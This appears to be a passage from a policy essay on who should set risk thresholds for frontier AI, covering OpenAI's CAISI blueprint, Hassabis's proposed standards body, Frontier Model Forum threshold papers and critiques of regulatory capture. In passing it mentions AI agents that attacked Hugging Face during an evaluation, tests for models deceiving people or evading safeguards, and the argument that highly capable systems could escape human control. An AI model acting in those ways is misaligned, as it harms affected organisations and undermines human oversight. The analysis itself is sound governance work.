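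The deadline rule can also be defended, although OpenAI doesn't spell out the argument. Without a deadline, an administration could in effect veto a model by leaving CAISI understaffed, which would keep the model off the market indefinitely without any official having to give a reason.

Events later in June strengthened the case against a veto. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, had welcomed the blueprint because civilian, mostly unclassified testing would be less likely to turn into licensing. In *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay that he says does not represent OpenAI's views, he argues that the administration's supposedly voluntary testing programme had already become compulsory licensing in practice. He writes that nobody, including the officials granting approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. He expected the officials to refuse every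 request for a general release until some standard existed. He also mentions reports that CAISI's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of that period.

Ball's example is persuasive, and OpenAI soon experienced the problem directly with GPT-5.6. But the example mainly shows that a government needs a written standard, as US aviation has, before it starts refusing permission.

### Does the mechanism match the principle?

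Suppose CAISI tests a new model and finds that its safeguards fail in half of the attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous virus. CAISI recommends that the developer hold the model back. The developer considers the tests unrealistic, publishes the finding with its reply, and releases the model that week. The developer has complied with every step of the evaluation process, and it has also decided how much risk the public should bear.

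One way to reconcile this with OpenAI's principle is to distinguish making rules from deciding individual cases. Governments regulate many activities without approving each instance. For example, a listed company must publish audited accounts, but no official decides whether its shares are worth buying. On this reading, elected governments decide what developers must test and disclose, and developers make their own decisions within those rules.

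Disclosure, however, is a weaker protection for the people who would die in an epidemic than for investors, who choose to take the risk described in a company's accounts. Most of those people never chose to use the model. The blueprint's rules also set no limit on risk. A developer has to explain why its residual risk is appropriately managed, but nobody outside the company has to be convinced.

OpenAI's proposal leaves two ways for a government to do more. First, developers would have to "implement appropriate safeguards" and would face consequences for breaching their "safety obligations", so an enforcer might argue that the company in the example had broken the law. The blueprint doesn't specify who would judge whether safeguards were appropriate, or how much CAISI's opinion would count. Second, OpenAI wants CAISI to give policymakers the information they need to decide on the pace of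 AI development, and to take on new responsibilities as needs become clearer. Congress could therefore later add a power to block models, though it would be unlikely to do so in time to stop a particular one.

CAISI's lack of capacity is a good reason to postpone mandatory evaluation, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's opposition to giving CAISI the power to block, which applies even after CAISI becomes capable of conducting those evaluations. OpenAI therefore objects to a gatekeeper on principle, or at least expects its objection to outlast the staff shortage.

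Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, is less worried about the missing veto. He thinks the document is much better than he expected and finds it hard to object to an evaluation with a time limit. He says that if the results were alarming enough, the executive branch and its security agencies would act even without statutory authority, and the leading developers would cooperate. He's probably right about an extreme case, but officials would then be improvising under pressure, which is what Ball complains about. A moderately bad result might not prompt anyone to act.

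### The Institute for Security and Technology's critique

On 18 June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on OpenAI's blueprint of the same title. Khan (2026) sets aside the company's motives and asks what it would take to make the plan work.

Khan thinks the "mandatory" framework becomes closer to advisory at the evaluation stage. CAISI would in effect be a well-funded team of testers whose findings the developer has to publish. The only remaining pressures on a developer that ignored a warning would be damage to its reputation and liability for any severe harm that followed. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework. It is weakest for the worst dangers, because liability does not undo an engineered epidemic or a loss of control.

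Khan's strongest point is that the deadline would release developers from evaluation when CAISI was most overloaded. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, and she expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more. She suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload, or giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs out of time. The extension seems clearly better than OpenAI's rule because it would still prevent indefinite delay without rewarding developers for submitting models when CAISI was short of staff.

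Other objections concern missing definitions and methods. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although its duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on the term. OpenAI's own framework does define severe harm, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI asks CAISI to develop measures with the developers, using data they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could rest on standards largely written by industry. She wants published methods and outside validation, with the final say left to the public agency.

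The audits have a similar weakness. An auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, among other requirements, and the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Khan also doubts that the country needs a new private assessment industry for roughly five frontier developers when government staff could do the assessments. Her broadest concern is that Congress could displace state laws years before the federal methods and assessors existed to replace them.

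OpenAI anticipated some of Khan's criticisms. It admits in the blueprint that reliable measures don't exist, asks for money and staff to develop them, and proposes to phase in new duties. It also describes its recommendations as guiding principles whose details others will need to refine. This fairly answers many of her complaints about drafting, but it doesn't explain why a missed deadline should lead to release instead of an extension, or what should happen when a developer rejects a serious warning. Khan agrees that keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and the public is a legitimate liberal aim, but she also considers the loss of the only hard stop a real harm to safety.

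### Altman's international forum

OpenAI never entirely gave up the international idea it floated in 2023. In February 2026, Altman said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate on AI and respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June, he and other AI executives discussed a standards forum with heads of government at the G7 summit in France. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits the idea to him.

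Altman set out the proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. Techmeme's *Sam Altman proposes a "US-led international forum" to establish AI standards* reproduces the article's summary, which says that labs develop the technology but citizens and their elected representatives "must make the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the proposal's main points. The United States would lead a forum of governments, independent technical experts and others that would set standards and impartially analyze capabilities and risks. Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman said the forum could act as a "governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely. His models for the forum included the IAEA, global aviation safety rules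 and international financial standards.

This arrangement is more forceful than CAISI's advisory evaluation, at least for outsiders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the forum as certifying countries and companies and rewarding those that comply with access to frontier models and markets. A country that wanted the best models would have a strong reason to accept the rules. It's less clear what would restrain an American developer, which already has the models and a large home market. The forum might close foreign markets to the company by withholding certification, but the published accounts don't describe a procedure for doing that.

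Inspection would also be difficult because, as SiliconANGLE points out, outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train models, whereas inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, recommends accepting the companies' offer on condition that governments and civil society join the standards process and the results are enforceable. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, concedes that the forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise. But *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, which she co-wrote, argues for an international agency, because a few companies or powerful states should not determine the technology's direction.

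Two weeks after Altman's article, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, restated the domestic plan in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, and that a stronger CAISI could shift policy towards preventing harm, with less reliance on accountability afterwards. That's a sensible aim, but whenever a developer disagrees with CAISI, the blueprint relies heavily on accountability afterwards.

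### Shared safety bars

By September OpenAI was asking for limits on development itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called on governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that developers should meet certain bars even if doing so slows the growth of capabilities. He acknowledged that frontier labs now largely set their own rules and urged Congress to pass mandatory requirements before it adjourned.

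The June blueprint had given democratic governments authority over the pace of AI in principle, but its concrete proposals were mostly about gathering information and testing models before release. In September Lehane asked for a standard that could apply while a company was still building a model. In June OpenAI had proposed reports on critical incidents involving deployed models. Those reports might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved were undergoing an evaluation. Lehane now also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing, and to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent.

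OpenAI had also become less particular about who acted first. It endorsed four more California bills, said it would support federal proposals it wouldn't have designed itself, and offered to develop standards with other labs "with or without government support". Lehane said these voluntary standards would complement federal law. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

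None of this changed the June position on blocking releases. Lehane did not propose giving CAISI or any other agency the power to stop a release, and he did not withdraw the sentence that ruled out that power. He referred readers to the blueprint as the path to a federal framework.

OpenAI can consistently support public rules and oppose a discretionary government veto, because a law can prohibit something without an official approving each case. A speed limit, for example, binds drivers who never asked permission to travel. Congress could make it illegal to continue training a model that had crossed a defined threshold, and courts could punish a company that did so. Lehane did not say who would measure whether a model had crossed the threshold, or what a court could order before any harm occurred. He did say that OpenAI would slow or stop by itself when continuing posed an unacceptable risk,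 as required by its own framework, which it applies until governments set a threshold.

### Safety cases and capability limits

In late September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks well. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers would have to prepare a safety case before a reinforcement learning run. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, as used in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert about it in time.

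Unlike the June evaluation, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI describing safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since the unpredictable abilities of new models make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines did not cover deployment, inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz called them a good list of aspirations but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend the veto to board members and technical staff.

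The guidelines give several executives a power that no public official would have under the blueprint. Executives know the model better than officials do and can act faster, but they work for the company that loses money when a run stops. In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named the company's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee as the bodies that might review or oversee these decisions.

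Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the end of November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay on pacing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Shared standards would include these limits, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed any of them. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that faithfully follows human intentions could escape human control if it became far more capable than people could understand. They also argue that society should decide how large that gap may become.

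Requiring a developer to prove its safeguards before going further is much like requiring it to apply for a licence, so the proposal brings OpenAI closer to what it said in 2023. But Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

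## Proposals from Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

Google DeepMind's best-known proposal came from its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who wants a new expert body, funded mostly by the industry, to test frontier models before release and eventually to decide which ones may be sold in the United States. The Frontier Model Forum discussed how to set thresholds in three 2025 papers and treated acceptable risk as a question for society, but it didn't ask any government to decide how much risk is acceptable.

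### How Google DeepMind accepts risk today

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Staff then add safeguards, assess the residual risk and write a safety case. The company releases such a model only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

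The company doesn't identify that function. It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, and says it will involve outside experts "as needed". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives the personal view of a staff member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who thought the update was a meaningful improvement but complained that it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

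Google DeepMind has made its criteria somewhat firmer over time. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from September 2025, gave conditions for accepting a risk only as examples and gave none for models that might undermine human control. Version 3.1 drops the words "for example" and adds conditions for those models. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's announcement of version 3.0, describe "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". These determinations are explicit in that someone at Google has to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Neither version specifies a level of risk, and both acknowledge that the assessments will often be partly subjective.

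When Google judges a model's residual risk, one factor it may consider is what other companies have already released. It uses a stricter test to judge whether a model has reached a misuse threshold, comparing it against a world without generative AI. Suppose a competitor has released a model that helps people make biological weapons and has weak safeguards. Google's equally capable model would still cross the threshold, but the company could reason that releasing it adds little danger because anyone who wants such help can already get it. Koessler and colleagues warned about this loophole in 2024.

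The framework also makes a good argument for common standards. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, the company recommends exceptionally strong security against theft of the weights, but says the whole field has to adopt it. If one company secures its weights at great expense and another leaves similar weights poorly protected, a thief will target the second company.

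Anthropic gave a similar reason for wanting public rules, but Google DeepMind doesn't ask in its framework for a law requiring everyone to adopt the safeguards. It gives governments a modest role. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities what they need to know.

### Hassabis's standards body

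Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, when he was still Google DeepMind's chief executive. He thinks artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. In his view, companies and countries are racing to build it faster than anyone can understand it, and even experts disagree about what will happen. He concludes that society needs more time for the next step and that the United States should start by setting up a standards body.

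His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and brokerage firms in the United States. The brokerage firms fund FINRA, and its employees write the rules and enforce them day to day. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and generally has to approve its rules.

The AI body would also get most of its money from the companies it tests. Hassabis's reason is that it would need world-class technical staff, whom AI companies also want to hire, and a great deal of computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing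 Award (computing's highest honour), alongside members from industry and government. He wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026.

The body would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by choosing benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and the scores a model must reach on them. Unlike Anthropic's coverage threshold, this one would cover a small company that trained a very capable model cheaply. Hassabis would also include foreign models and open models, whose weights anyone can download.

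Because the body would keep updating the benchmarks as AI improves, it might raise the scores that trigger testing. A model dangerous enough to test in 2026 could then fall below the threshold in 2028 without having become any safer. This matters most for open models, since Hassabis told Axios that serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months. The body could avoid the problem by raising the threshold for dangerous capabilities only if society's defences had improved, but Hassabis doesn't discuss this.

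At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models for review "up to 30 days before release". This wording makes 30 days a maximum, though Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, an analysis for Fortune, describes it as a minimum. Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could comply by handing over a model a few days before launch, which would leave little time to find and fix a serious problem.

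The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk abilities, and might also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would design them with the developers at first, but Hassabis wants it eventually to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to do well on them.

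Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the system could quickly become compulsory, and frontier models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the US market. Hassabis doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were ready. The developers would have some interest in finding that they weren't, since they could ignore the results until the system became compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

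Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary". Semafor reported this as a call for a potential mandated pause, which is stronger than what he wrote. He doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or whether a developer could refuse. A federally supervised body might help with the antitrust problem Amodei raised, if the law let it organise an agreement that competitors couldn't safely make among themselves.

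### Who would set the bar

Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would set the standards for models and the government would oversee the body. The most important choice would be the pass mark. Suppose the body tests whether a model helps novices complete the steps needed to make a virus, and finds that it raises their success rate from 5% to 12%. Someone would still have to decide whether a model with that result may go on sale. Hassabis gives the body responsibility for developing the assessment protocols, so presumably it would make this decision too, but he doesn't propose a level of acceptable risk for it to apply.

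The government would have some influence through its oversight, its board seats and its part in the national security tests. If the arrangement followed FINRA closely, a federal agency would also have to approve the body's protocols before they took effect. The government would then ratify a threshold that experts had proposed, which would answer much of the complaint that a private body was deciding for everybody. But Hassabis says only that the body would be "federally overseen", which could mean anything from approving each pass mark to reviewing an annual report.

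In its compulsory form, Hassabis's plan is stricter than OpenAI's advisory evaluations or Anthropic's remedies after a violation. It would keep models off the US market until they passed the testing body's evaluation, much as the FAA does with new airliners.

The plan covers models that companies use only internally in less detail. Hassabis would only "encourage" developers to follow good practices such as strong cybersecurity and vetting of key staff. The formal review would come shortly before release, which would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. By October he was emphasizing this kind of danger more. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that he called such incidents "early warning shots" and urged AI companies to learn about containment from experts in biology and nuclear safety.

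In Dublin he also defended giving the work to a nimble standards body. He said even AI scientists don't agree on what the risks are or how big they are, so the tests have to change faster than ordinary regulation can. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* quotes him as wanting certification "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and saying some kind of international body would eventually be needed. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put more weight on legislation and said parts of the industry had to get over their "allergy" to regulation.

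Hassabis is right that a legislature shouldn't write benchmark questions into a statute. Scientific disagreement is a good reason to let experts choose the tests and revise them often, but a weaker reason to let them choose how much risk the public bears. Two scientists could agree that a model adds a one in 10,000 chance of an epidemic each year and still disagree about whether its benefits justify that chance. Their training doesn't answer that question, and nobody outside the body has chosen them to answer it. Congress could leave the tests to the body but give it a written standard to apply, or at least require a public official to approve the standard the body picks.

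### Whether Google adopted the plan

The essay doesn't commit Google to the plan. Hassabis doesn't promise that Google will submit its next model for review or help pay for the body. He signed the essay with his titles at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company he also ran, but published it in his own newsletter. Axios called it a "personal manifesto". When Kahn listed the plan's supporters a week later, the executives came from Microsoft, Block and Box, not Google.

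The essay is still better evidence of Google's intentions than most personal essays would be, because Hassabis ran the company's main AI laboratory and had spent months discussing the idea with the Trump administration and other developers. By October he was chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and he was still promoting a standards body. The joint body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning for early 2027 may resemble his proposal. Until Google endorses the compulsory stage, however, that part is better attributed to Hassabis than to the company.

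### Should the industry pay its own judge?

The plan got an unusually friendly reception. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, both called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former chief AI adviser, generally opposes licensing but thought the plan had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a similar body under the SEC, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to propose. The SEC already has legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, although AI safety is far from its usual work.

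The main criticism is that a body funded by AI companies might hesitate to fail their most valuable models. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation inevitably creates conflicts of interest. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of the harm.

FINRA's record gives these critics some support. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Kahn also reports an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, though SLCG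 thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms on securities litigation, but it is hard to explain why FINRA labelled no firms if it was using the power as intended.

Hassabis's design partly answers the criticism. Most of the board would be independent, the government would oversee the body, and the secret tests would make it harder for developers to shape the results. Industry funding also solves a problem, because CAISI has had trouble getting the staff and money to do similar work. Bennett's complaint about fines would matter less once the tests were compulsory, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense, but not a refusal to let it sell its main product.

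The worry about lenient standards is harder to answer. FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. The United States has only about five frontier developers, and each would provide a large share of the new body's budget. While the system was voluntary, a developer that disliked a result could stop submitting its models and perhaps withdraw its funding. A law that required every frontier developer to pay a fixed levy would largely remove that threat. It would also take control of the budget away from the companies, which is what Anthropic hoped to achieve with a common fund for evaluators. Neither measure would stop the experts on the board from sharing the industry's outlook, and many of the best-qualified people have worked for these companies or may want to.

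Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, rejects the general approach. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, points to Meta's attempts at self-governance from about 2018, which she thinks served mainly to delay government scrutiny. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and "truly independent supervision". She was criticising Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption and President Trump's promise of "tremendous self-regulation", so not all of her argument applies to Hassabis. His body would have a federal overseer, which Meta's programmes lacked, and its tests would eventually be mandatory. But the comparison suggests that if the body looks respectable enough during its voluntary stage, Congress may feel that it no longer has to act, and the tests may never become mandatory.

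Kahn also objects that a US test wouldn't affect a foreign government that built a dangerous model only for its own military. He says the test could influence foreign developers who want American customers, much as many countries rely on decisions by the US drug regulator. He concludes that FINRA may not be the best template, but that the current administration may not accept anything stronger.

### The Forum's first paper and the Paris session

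The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (7 February 2025) compares several types of threshold, including outcome-based thresholds, an approach Meta had published a few days earlier. A developer using this approach starts with a disaster it wants to prevent, lists ways someone could cause it, and tests whether its model would make any of them possible.

The Forum accepts that risk thresholds relate most directly to what society cares about, and notes that regulators set them in aviation. Because AI risks are hard to estimate, it considers capability thresholds an effective compromise for now. It adds that setting risk thresholds would involve difficult value judgements and should follow "a multilateral discussion" among stakeholders. It says thresholds can help regulators, among others, prepare for hazards, but doesn't say that a regulator should have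 the final word.

The Forum and Google DeepMind took part in such a discussion the same month, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought them together with Meta, the EU AI Office, two non-profits (SaferAI and Humane Intelligence), and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The organisers' account doesn't attribute views to individual participants, so it doesn't show what the Forum or Google DeepMind argued.

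Participants acknowledged that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which depends on values, and that a precise probability can hide this. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to take part continuously in setting thresholds. Some stressed that AI is too new and too general for the methods of older industries. Others pointed out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. The nuclear comparison is a fair reply to the Forum's brief, which would postpone risk thresholds until estimation methods improve but doesn't specify how good those methods have to be.

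Governments had promised at Seoul to have proposals for shared risk thresholds by this summit. Instead, the session on thresholds ended with open questions, including what should happen when a company crosses a threshold.

### A common threshold for biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (12 May 2025) tries to identify a threshold that the industry already shares. All six member companies had some version of the same test, though they differed on the details: whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The table combines the companies' definitions from the brief with the Forum's account of their baselines from a month later.

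| Company | Whom the model helps | How much help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources from 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | A person or group with few resources | A "substantial increase" in ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated at the time |
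| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Enough to succeed at complex biological work | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Someone with moderate skills, such as a science degree | "Meaningful uplift" | Currently available tools and information |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |

These differences could lead two companies to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a new model can guide a novice through most of the work of making a known virus, and a competitor's public model can already do the same. The new model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold because it adds a great deal to what the tools of 2021 could do. Meta's approach compares it with other frontier models, so it might not count as a new danger.

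The Forum also acknowledges that its consensus does not settle how much help is acceptable. Every company qualifies the amount with a word like "significant" or "material", and the Forum says developers must use their own judgement. It suggests that a shared definition might be useful. It recommends basing the decision on several kinds of evidence, such as studies of how much a model helps novices in practice, but says it remains unclear which combination is enough. The brief is a useful description of what companies test for, but a government that adopted its wording as law would still have to define "significant" or leave that to the companies.

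### What the Forum said about governments

Of the Frontier Model Forum's publications, the technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (18 June 2025) comes closest to addressing who should have the authority to set thresholds. Alongside capability thresholds, it describes thresholds for "acceptable" training or deployment, which a developer can use to judge whether its safeguards are good enough to proceed. It explains residual risk more clearly than many companies' own policies do.

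The report then discusses what a developer should compare its model with. One option is to fix a standard at a particular date and keep it. A company that does this may fall behind less careful competitors, and the Forum doubts that developers could maintain such standards without common industry rules or an international agreement. The other option is to count only the risk that each new model adds, which the Forum warns can lead to "risk creep". For example, if every company accepts a model that adds less than one expected attack a century, ten models that each add 0.9 would all be accepted, but together they would add nine expected attacks a century.

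Companies have dealt with this problem in different ways. Google said in its framework at the time that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others did the same. Version 3.0 no longer includes this condition. Anthropic used the resources of 2023 as a fixed baseline for its first assessment, but allowed itself to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. The Frontier Model Forum thinks the solution would benefit from "harmonized practices and approaches across industry". Harmonisation would make the companies' decisions more consistent, but it wouldn't ensure that the public would accept the combined risk. A government could set a single baseline and limit the total risk, but the Forum doesn't ask for either.

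The Forum ends the report by asking what level of risk from frontier AI is acceptable. It says the question goes beyond technical considerations and that the final decision requires "inclusive public discourse", advice from diverse stakeholders and "appropriate governance structures". It adds that developers can help by being open about their thresholds and how they reach decisions. This implies that companies shouldn't decide alone, as the other developers also say. But "appropriate governance structures" could mean a regulator, an industry body like the one Hassabis later proposed, or a committee that companies consult before deciding for themselves.

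None of the three papers calls for governments to set or approve thresholds. The Forum may have kept its language general because it represents six competitors who didn't all want the same rules, and because its papers mainly describe technical practice. It listed acceptable risk among the areas in which its members were still working. The only request at the end of the June report is for comments from researchers and organisations.

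## Critics who doubt the motives or reject the idea

Some critics think the companies want regulation because it would protect their profits, while others think the companies have asked for far too little. A third group, which includes President Trump, doubts that government should set risk thresholds at all.

### How regulation can serve the regulated

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials or rules that are supposed to restrain it. An agency depends on the companies for technical knowledge, and its staff may hope to work for them later. The companies follow the agency's work closely, while most voters barely notice it. Officials can come to treat the companies' interests as the public's without anyone taking a bribe. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which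 in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

Established companies can also gain from a rule that officials enforce honestly, if most of the costs of complying are fixed. Suppose compliance costs every AI developer $25 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but more than the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million.

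David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this argument about Amodei's November proposals. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him calling them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thought the rules would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use. In July, Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's standards body. By August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he was calling its claim to be self-regulating a "total fig leaf" and comparing the body to the queue at a motor vehicle office.

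OpenAI has described the same mechanism itself. In 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, it told California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later, it asked California to add monitoring and security requirements during model development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company. Kimura thought such costs could become a "moat" around established developers if the rules spread to smaller ones, but he also thought the protections might be necessary.

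The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that open developers found hard to meet would therefore weaken the two companies' cheapest competitors.

### Alarm and the share offerings

In early June 2026, around the time they published their requests for federal legislation, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced preliminary filings to sell shares to the public. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report, quotes Gary Marcus, an academic critic of AI hype, as saying the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" in response to a public backlash. Warnings of danger might also raise a company's value more directly, because investors may reason that a model powerful enough to be dangerous can do a lot of paid work.

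In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It was also preparing its share offering and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. If all developers slowed down together, Anthropic would probably stay ahead.

But the marketing theory doesn't explain everything. Investors might like hearing that a product is powerful, but they would presumably be less pleased to hear that a regulator could block its sale. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) links to a report that Wedbush, an investment firm, expected Amodei's November essay to make little near-term difference to Anthropic's revenue or computing costs.

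Amodei also appears to have made his strongest request after the offering. A photograph in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) shows him at Nasdaq on 19 November ahead of the expected offering, and he published the essay on 30 November. A listed company still has an interest in its share price, though. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion article that describes Anthropic as already listed, suggests a different motive, that Google's new Gemini 4 was catching up. Karpf and OhmyNews could both be right about a company whose lead is shrinking. But if critics would suspect Anthropic whether it was gaining or losing ground, its competitive position isn't much evidence about its motives.

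### Do exemptions for small developers answer the charge?

Anthropic's main reply to the worry about costs is that its framework exempts small developers. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework covers a developer only if it exceeds a revenue or research-spending threshold as well as the compute threshold.

Sacks objects that leading models now take roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train, about 100 times the compute threshold. In a post quoted by OhmyNews, he says a start-up that fine-tunes (further trains) an open model of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would presumably inherit "the full weight of the regime". But compute is not the only test in the June framework, which exempts a start-up that earns $20 million unless it spends more than $1 billion on research. Anthropic's spokesperson said the October draft bill represents the framework's proposals, so the bill should keep this exemption,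 but Sacks is right about start-ups if it does not.

The exemption helps mid-sized companies less. In the earlier example, a developer that has just reached the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance, 100 times the share that the largest company would spend. Such a developer is also a more serious rival to Anthropic than a tiny start-up is. Congress could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties or paying evaluators from a levy proportional to revenue.

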